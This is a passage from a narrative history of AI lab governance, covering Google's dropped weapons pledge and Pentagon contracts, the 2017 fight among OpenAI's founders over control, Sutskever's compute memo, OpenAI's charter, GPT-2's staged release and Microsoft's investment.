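Google removed that passage in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The 2018 pledge was a published policy, not a contract, so Google could change it on its own. The terms of the 2014 sale remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the original ban expired, the parties agreed to drop it, or Google thinks it still complies.

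In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned that October, said that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them. OpenAI and several other companies signed similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using the company's products.

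Google's employees did most of what people had expected them to do if the company broke the ban. More than 580 signed an open letter against the deal, some spoke to journalists, and several resigned, but the contract remained in force. Classified work also makes it harder for employees to protect such a ban, because engineers can't refuse to work on a project they don't know about.

Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, was one of those who left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that Hassabis maintained afterwards that its principles "haven't changed". Turner objects to building "a world-reshaping technology on personal trust". He is a critic explaining his own resignation, but he had worked for the people he was asked to trust.

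Some London staff responded with a campaign to form a union, which Nolan traces to the removal of the weapons pledge. They began the formal attempt in May 2026. A recognised union could at least negotiate with Google under rules that Google had not written. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

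## 2016–2018: OpenAI's founders fight over who would control AGI

OpenAI's founders had set out to compete with the company that owned the most computers, but at first they didn't think computers were the main problem. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". By July 2017 he believed that even the best ideas wouldn't produce AGI if the computers were too slow. Fast enough computers would cost billions of dollars, and anyone who could bring in that much money was in a position to ask for control.

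The computing deal that Microsoft offered in September 2016 had already raised the problem on a small scale. Musk and Altman had hoped Microsoft would donate spare time on its machines, but the researchers wanted guaranteed access. Musk suggested having no contract, and within four days Microsoft offered one that either side could end at any time. Musk agreed, provided Microsoft didn't use the arrangement in its publicity. He wrote that not looking like part of Microsoft's marketing was worth far more than $50 million. Nine months later, Sutskever asked for ten times as many processors.

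### The memo of July 2017

Sutskever explained the change in an update to Musk on 12 June 2017. A lab can use its computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he thought 95% of progress came from the big, fast experiments. Until recently nobody could run a single experiment across many machines, so a university could keep up with Google, whose extra machines only let it run more experiments at once. Now researchers could combine hundreds of processors and run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. A lab therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to be competitive.

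He turned this into a general argument on 12 July, in a memo called "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI later published. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from programs that took seven to ten days to train, and he put this down to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep the details in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger program. The amount of computing in an experiment is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times how long it runs. With the time fixed at about ten days, a lab can run a larger experiment only by getting more chips or faster ones, and both cost money.

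Sutskever granted that several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. But he thought researchers would find them once they had the hardware, just as physicists would quickly figure out how the universe works with a big enough particle accelerator. The comparison assumes what he needed to show, since a bigger accelerator might leave physicists just as puzzled.

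Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind gave each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever had worked at Google Brain until 2015, so he could guess better than most outsiders, but he was also asking Musk, his main donor, for money and had reason not to guess low. He wanted 5,000 processors as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. That would have taken nearly all of the $20 million a year that Musk was giving, and left OpenAI with a twentieth of Google Brain's processors. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

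Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the lab to get far ahead of its rivals, not just catch up. One item on his list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Yet less than two years earlier, the founders had started OpenAI because they feared that one lab would get too far ahead.

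The memo also made predictions precise enough to check:

| Prediction | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solves adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool a program | August 2017 | Researchers still had no complete solution years later |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | OpenAI's robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019 but usually failed on the hardest scrambles |
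| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | At least five years too early |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | About five years too early; in September 2025 an OpenAI system solved every problem set at the university world finals |
| There are convincing chatbots, but none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |
| AI hardware speeds up tenfold every year | 2021–2022 | Nvidia's leading chip became about eight times faster in five years |
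| At the earliest, researchers find the algorithm for AGI | 2023–2025 | No leading lab claimed to have done so by the end of 2025 |

Sutskever was much too optimistic about dates, but he was right that bigger experiments would drive progress. He was mostly wrong about what those experiments would be. He expected AGI to come from programs competing against each other in simulated worlds, but the largest advances came from language models trained on written text, often for a month or more. Chips also improved far more slowly than he expected, so labs had to buy many more of them, which increased OpenAI's need for money. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. That was more than twelve times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

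### "The triggering event"

By mid-July 2017 Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman agreed that OpenAI might have to stop being only a nonprofit. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit form had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, with its date written as two question marks.

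On 11 August an OpenAI program beat some of the world's best players at a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a fast battle game normally played by teams of five. The program had learned by playing against itself. Sutskever called this kind of training "magical", because you can always learn from an opponent who always matches your skill. That night Musk wrote to the other founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

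The victory was limited. Sutskever had warned in June that the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger, and players who tried the program soon found odd tactics that beat it. But the program kept improving with more computing power. Brockman testified in 2026 that the result convinced everyone at OpenAI that computing power was the key resource and that donations would not pay for enough of it, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

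### Shares and seats

The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating how to set up a company that investors could put money into. They considered more than twenty versions, according to Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI. Zilis worked for Musk and later had children with him, but her 2017 notes clearly record the other founders' worries.

Zilis met Brockman and Sutskever at the end of August and sent Musk a list of their open questions. Brockman and Sutskever would accept Musk having little control if he spent little time on the company, or a lot of control if he spent a lot of time on it, but they didn't want him to have more control for less time. They wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start. They also insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk could have nearly full control for two or three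 years, but after that power had to be spread out, whatever happened to the other founders. Musk replied within minutes that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start a company.

Musk was already beginning to use his donations as leverage. That month Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's fortune, held back the usual $5 million quarterly donation to OpenAI, and Musk told him to keep holding it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists this exchange among the trial exhibits.

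Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. Sutskever and Brockman proposed giving him 51.20%, with 11.01% each for themselves and Altman and about 16% for employees. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he needed $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars and that not having control had hurt him before.

The makeup of the board was harder to settle. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for the other founders. Musk replied on 13 September that he should appoint four members. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. Four seats would give him 57% of a board of seven, 33% of a board of 12 and 25% of a board of 16. He called 25% his minimum comfort level.

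Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had meant his majority stake to shrink quickly as investors joined, Bloomberg reported. His email from the time supports this, but the board rules he proposed would have let him keep control if he changed his mind. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have kept a newcomer out. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and preserved his majority, indefinitely. The other three founders could also have blocked candidates they distrusted, but they could not have used the rule to escape their initial minority.

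Brockman described the worst of the meetings to the jury. Musk had just given each co-founder a Tesla, which Brockman took as an attempt to butter them up, and Sutskever had brought Musk a painting of a Tesla in return. When the others refused him control, Musk sat silently for several minutes, said "I decline", and stormed around the table. Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Musk then took the painting and asked on his way out when they would be leaving OpenAI. Brockman was a defendant and had a motive to make Musk look frightening, though Musk also repeatedly broke off discussions abruptly in his emails from those weeks. TechCrunch dates the meeting to late August, so the talks continued after it. By mid-September Musk was writing that he had "a really good feeling about this", and on 15 September Birchall registered a public benefit corporation for him called Open Artificial Intelligence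 Technologies.

### The email about dictatorship

Five days later, on 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said that he and Brockman had been about to make their final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They had been afraid to raise their real worries in case they lost Musk and Altman as partners. They had also not thought seriously about what would happen if OpenAI succeeded, because doing so "seemed so hubristic".

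Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had also said that he had to be chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. Sutskever and Brockman concluded that absolute control was extremely important to him and that he would probably keep it as AGI came closer. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They answered that once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so threatening to resign would no longer give them much power over him.

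They then used Musk's favourite argument against him. They wrote that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could create a different one.

Sutskever and Brockman's argument against Musk was better than the one he had used against Hassabis, which relied mostly on Hassabis's character and offered little evidence. They needed to show only that nothing would stop Musk if he changed his mind about giving up control, not that he would become a tyrant, and his plan for the board supported this. Their reasoning resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, applied to a person instead of a machine, because a man who intends to keep power will promise to give it up, just as a sincere man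 would, while he still needs his partners.

The evidence about Musk's intentions was weaker. Many people want to run the companies they fund without wanting to rule the world. Musk could also have argued that a new company needs someone who can make decisions, and that a board of equals might lose to Google while its members disagreed. The email did not describe the better structure its senders had in mind. It also repeated the charge against Hassabis without evidence, while DeepMind's founders were asking Google for a board that no single party could control.

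Altman later testified that when the founders discussed what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Altman was recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and the remark, if Musk made it, sounds like an idle thought. It still illustrates the problem, because a person with sole control could pass it to an heir. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers she suspected a number of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

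### An argument that fits everyone

Sutskever and Brockman did not trust Altman either. In the same email, they told him they did not understand his "cost function", the quantity a neural network is trained to minimize. They meant that they couldn't tell what he was after. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

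They also credited Altman with having "stood his ground" on who would control AGI, while they had been ready to avoid the question. But Altman had a personal interest in opposing Musk's control, because he wanted the top job himself. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press investigation that reported that Altman made a secret deal with Brockman and Sutskever to get the title, in exchange for agreeing to resign under certain conditions. Thezvi thinks Altman is often less than candid, but finds his version of the break with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

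The two men also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. They admitted that they had not pushed on control because they thought their shares were good enough, and compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

Brockman had another reason not to be neutral, because that year Altman gave him a stake in the Altman family office, worth $10 million at the time. Birchall warned Musk that this would give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam." Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras while urging OpenAI to merge with it. He testified that he had told colleagues about the shares but had not told Musk directly, because "Elon is sometimes hard to get a hold of."

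The founders had argued against Hassabis that one person might end up controlling AGI, that nobody could verify his intentions, and that the danger was too great to rely on his word. Once Musk's partners imagined OpenAI winning, the same claims applied to Musk, then to Altman and anyone else who might run the company. The argument supports limits on whoever is in charge, but not replacing one trusted person with another. Musk had used it for that purpose in 2013, when he tried to buy DeepMind, and the founders had partly done the same in 2015.

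Musk replied nine minutes later and did not mention dictatorship. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote. He wrote that they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". In court he said that they had gone back on their agreement and had really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Their email had offered to give up their shares, but that was easy to offer while rejecting the deal.

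Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, according to Zilis, he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found some of their behaviour childish, and planned to step away for ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them. She added that the move towards a for-profit had annoyed Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator who had questioned Jaan Tallinn in 2011, and that he might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, which was still a small fraction of $10 billion.

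### Brockman's diary

Musk now wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI, he asked for two more board seats and wanted the two men to promise to stay for some time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never accepted. Brockman's private notes from this period became the most quoted documents in the lawsuit, and Gonzalez Rogers cited them in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial.

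In September 2017 (as dated by Fortune, 2026), Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public mission. He thought they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He added that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him".

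Musk's lawyers argued that these lines showed Brockman wanted to get rich and knew that a conversion would betray Musk, who had paid for OpenAI, yet he later took part in one anyway. They pointed out that his stake in OpenAI had become worth almost $30 billion. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked him why he had not given $29 billion of it to the charity, since he had once thought $1 billion would be enough. Brockman replied that the nonprofit now held shares worth more than $150 billion because of work done after Musk left.

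OpenAI reads the same entries as showing that Brockman was trying to avoid a lie. In its account, he did not want to accept Musk's conditions and then break them, so he and Sutskever didn't accept them. The line about stealing, in this reading, referred to a plan to remove Musk from the board and convert OpenAI without him. They decided against removing him. Brockman testified at the trial that removing Musk felt right for the mission but wrong personally, according to Lopatto's (2026) coverage for The Verge.

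OpenAI's reading reflects the full entries more accurately than the excerpts in Musk's filing do. Musk's side also cut a quotation from Musk to make him sound more attached to the nonprofit. The filing says he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, but in the notes of the September call he asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a philanthropic company that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something", though he also said the nonprofit should still exist in some form. At trial he said he had no objection to a for-profit AI company, only to turning a charity into one.

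But OpenAI also claims that its founders' preference for a for-profit "was not a secret" from Musk, and this is hard to reconcile with Brockman's expectation that Musk could correctly call them dishonest. Brockman's private diary is better evidence on this point than a company's statement during a lawsuit. The diary shows that he wanted money, wanted Musk gone and felt guilty about both, but it doesn't show that he or Altman had planned in 2015 to turn the charity into a business.

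The 6 November entry also records Musk's views on fundraising. He complained that he had expected to be one donor among several but had ended up giving 70% of the cash, and that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. But he encouraged Brockman to try, and Brockman came away determined to outdo Musk at something he was good at.

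### "Certain failure relative to Google"

One idea was to sell digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering, a very fashionable way to raise money that winter. OpenAI says Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that the sale could raise $10 billion. OpenAI's safety researchers worried about its unintended effects, and by the end of the month Musk had decided it would destroy the organisation's credibility.

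On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher until Musk hired him for Tesla the previous June, sent Musk a chart. OpenAI had lent Tesla some of its people to help with its self-driving software before the hire, and Musk wrote at the time that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". The chart showed how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had between 20 and 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded it to the other founders and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said that without immediate and dramatic action, everyone except Google would become irrelevant.

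The chart was poor evidence for this. Karpathy himself called it an imperfect measure, since not every company cares about publishing, and Google employed far more researchers than OpenAI. But Musk had been saying for more than a year that OpenAI was falling behind, and Sutskever's estimates of processors were much stronger evidence of it.

Brockman replied that night with a plan for a huge expansion. He wanted custom hardware, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. He reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Then he explained how OpenAI could win support:

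- It should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because it owed its duty to humanity.
- It should work harder on safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."
- It should give governments advice they could trust more than a company's.
- It should do things that benefited other researchers and keep competitors honest by example.

He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Musk had also said in September that it was vital not to lose the "moral high ground" while changing to a for-profit. Both men probably believed in the mission, but they also understood that it brought in staff, money and political influence. Brockman's first promise is hard to reconcile with his diary, in which he had concluded less than three months earlier that he truly wanted the for-profit, though "try our best" was not a firm commitment.

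His point about safety was more substantial. He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that communism was better than death in a nuclear war, and not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, he was saying that e should be well below 1, because a rival's victory was not as bad as a disaster. A lab that believes this can be careful even when it is losing. But he made this point in an email about how to catch up with Google, and he also claimed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That forecast made it much easier to believe that OpenAI could race and be careful at once.

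Karpathy replied to Musk an hour later, more bluntly, that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. If it kept publishing anyway, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance immediately and use it on a larger scale. This was a serious objection to the counterweight argument, since a second lab that is too weak to restrain the leader and gives away its research may only help the leader get further ahead.

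Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, argued in an email that OpenAI should attach itself to the company "as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving car in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more cars, and the profits would pay for AGI. Musk forwarded the email and said Karpathy was exactly right. He wrote that even with Tesla, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, but not zero. The self-driving system took much longer than Karpathy expected.

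Sutskever and Brockman had already said in September that they disliked involving Tesla because its directors owed a duty to shareholders, who wanted the highest return, and OpenAI's mission might require something else. Most of OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. A merger would also have given Musk, who ran Tesla, much of the control that the others had just refused him.

Musk announced his departure at a staff meeting on 20 February 2018. According to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026), he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI. Several people told Semafor for its 2023 article *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* that he had left after failing to take over. In 2026 he told the jury that he had lost confidence in the others. These reasons are compatible, and the emails support parts of each. He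 had wanted control, did not get it, and thought OpenAI would fail without it.

Brockman testified that Musk told him he would build an AGI competitor inside Tesla, because the most important thing was to have some counterweight to Google. *Open AI’s direct examination of Brockman is pretty sedate so far* (2026), an entry in The Verge's live coverage, reports that Musk said the work would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". Only Brockman's testimony supports that last detail. If it is true, Musk was planning to build AGI without telling Tesla's shareholders, although he had proposed the name Freemind for a lab whose work would be freely available.

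Musk was still pessimistic on 26 December 2018, when he wrote to the other founders that, without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Humanity's future, he wrote, was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI redacted when it published the email. The Tech Emails, an archive of court documents, gives the name as Demis. OpenAI was still doing some of its computing on Google's machines, though Altman had told Musk nine days before the email that he was working on a deal to move that computing to Microsoft.

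## 2018–2021: The charter, GPT-2, Microsoft's money and the departure of Anthropic's founders

Seven weeks after Elon Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving, the organisation published a charter, a page of principles to guide it until someone built AGI. Its founders had argued the previous autumn over which of them might become a dictator. In the charter, OpenAI made a promise that companies rarely make to competitors. If another project that was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

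### The promise to stop competing

In the charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefited everyone.

OpenAI wrote that it was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

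In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the runner-up can help most by promising to drop out, because a leader that believes the promise can take every precaution.

A rival in the lead would have had little reason to believe OpenAI. The charter names no judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the rival had good values, took enough care and was likely to succeed soon. The best evidence about the rival's progress would be secret, and a lab that had spent billions trying to win would find it easy to conclude that its competitor was not careful enough.

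The promise also covers only rivals that OpenAI trusts. If a careless Google came close to AGI, the charter would let OpenAI keep racing it. In a close race, the trigger might never be met. If four labs were equally likely to succeed first, each would have at most a one in four chance, even if AGI was certain to arrive within two years.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the promise, or explained why it hasn't. The time limit may soon matter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he is right, the odds that somebody will succeed within two years should be better than even by January 2027. To invoke the promise, OpenAI would also have to admit that a competitor was ahead and could be trusted. It came closest to joining a competitor in November 2023, when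 the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, Reuters reported at the time. Amodei declined. The directors were trying to end a leadership crisis, not responding to news that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

The promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but its leaders no longer emphasise it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not mention the charter, but he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commits OpenAI to much less, because companies can collaborate on safety and still compete. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit.

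### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI had also written in the charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It first did so on 14 February 2019, when it announced a program called GPT-2 but withheld the full version.

GPT-2 is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. By predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again, it can write whole paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the researchers trained it on 8 million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had approved. Training adjusted the network's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gave a higher probability to the word that really came next. Researchers measure success at this by perplexity:

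perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the network gave to the correct word wᵢ after seeing the words before it, and N is the number of words in the test. A perplexity of 10 means the network was about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Without any training on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99. GPT-2 was much less impressive at working out what a pronoun refers to, answering 70.7% of questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier program and more than 92% for people.

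GPT-2 could write a coherent page, though it usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its samples were reasonable. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, abuse, spam and phishing messages, or to impersonate others. Extinction was not on the list. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called the decision an experiment. It expected that some researchers could copy the program, but hoped to give everyone time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a plan of staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying how people used them:

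| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published a paper but withheld the training data |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

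The partners' findings were mixed. In August, OpenAI reported an experiment by two Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. By November the researchers had compared versions of GPT-2, and readers rated the largest 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest version, although a separate team had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write jihadist or white supremacist propaganda.

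OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full version's text, but admitted that this was not good enough to use alone. If one post in a thousand were machine-written and the detector mistook 5% of human posts for machine writing, it would correctly flag 950 posts in a million and wrongly flag about 50,000.

The lack of known misuse was reassuring, but it didn't show whether the delay had prevented harm or there had been little harm to prevent. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since people who run disinformation campaigns don't advertise their methods, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

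### Was the warning a publicity stunt?

Many language researchers were hostile from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the press. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular tool for building neural networks, was among those who called the decision fearmongering and a publicity stunt. In a tweet reproduced by The Next Web, the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large version but no researcher he knew had.

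Gardner made the most damaging complaint, which was that if OpenAI wanted experts to assess a danger, it should have shown them the program first. OpenAI also ended its announcement by saying that it was hiring, and less than a month later it unveiled a company designed to attract investors. But the phrase "too dangerous" came from headlines, including one in Wired, and not from OpenAI's announcement. The decision also annoyed many of the people OpenAI wanted to recruit, so it would have been a strange stunt to aim at researchers.

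Others thought OpenAI was wrong about the danger itself. The Gradient's open letter *OpenAI* compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had done little lasting damage because everybody learned that photographs could be fake. The letter argued that people can learn to distrust machine-written text only if they know how easily anyone can produce it.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied on Twitter that the point was to start a conversation about who should assess such risks and how. The Lowdown Blog (2019) reported that Miles Brundage, who also worked on policy there, called a full release "irreversible". This was the best argument for waiting, since a lab can release a model later but can't recall it once it's out. But OpenAI could have made the same argument for keeping GPT-2 secret forever, so it doesn't settle how long a lab should wait.

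OpenAI's view of the episode has since changed. In 2025 the company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage, who had left by then, replied that none of the caution had rested on that expectation, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He accused OpenAI of setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing products unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 announcement supports him, since the risks it described, spam and fake news, don't require a sudden jump to AGI. Altman nevertheless called the concern "a misplaced worry" in 2026, though he credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them.

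In 2024 Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared the episode to trading on a market, where a trader can predict a change correctly but get the timing wrong. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a similar model for about $20.

Researchers still took staged release seriously. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers could criticise the developer without fear of losing that access. But a company can release a model in stages only if it keeps control of it. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its makers began offering limited access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

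OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, by never releasing the model. From June 2020 it ran GPT-3 on its supplier's machines and charged customers to use it. This let it cut off anyone who misused the model, and it was also a good business. Withholding the model now served both caution and profit, which makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge.

### A cap on profits

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a capped-profit company to address a problem that had divided its founders two years earlier, which was that donations could not pay for enough computers. Outsiders could invest in the company, but the nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI said its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

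The cap on investors' returns would matter only if AGI brought in more money than any company had ever earned. Most of that money would then belong to a charity with a duty to humanity. OpenAI later warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, pointed out that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit from the deal mainly by renting computers to OpenAI.

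Microsoft invested $1 billion that month, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. It could also block any merger, dissolution or change of structure, because these needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. This weakened the promise in the charter, since Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from helping a safer rival by merging with it.

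A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never rejected a request, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that by early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on its investments. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure.

### What frightened Microsoft

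Microsoft's executives had shown little sign of believing that AGI was close. In early 2018, when OpenAI wanted far more computing than Microsoft was willing to donate, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Microsoft on the way out. Eric Horvitz, one of Microsoft's most senior scientists, suggested that Microsoft and OpenAI work on AI to extend human abilities, but sensed little interest. He suspected that OpenAI's game-playing programs were meant to support Musk's warnings by showing AI crushing people.

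Scott changed his mind about OpenAI after Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018. He explained why in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. It became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the largest BERT, even with Google's design to follow, because its computers were not up to the job. Google had already had the model for at least six months by then. Scott admits in the email that he was wrong to dismiss the leading labs while they competed at "game-playing" stunts. When he looked into the gap with Google, he got "very, very worried".

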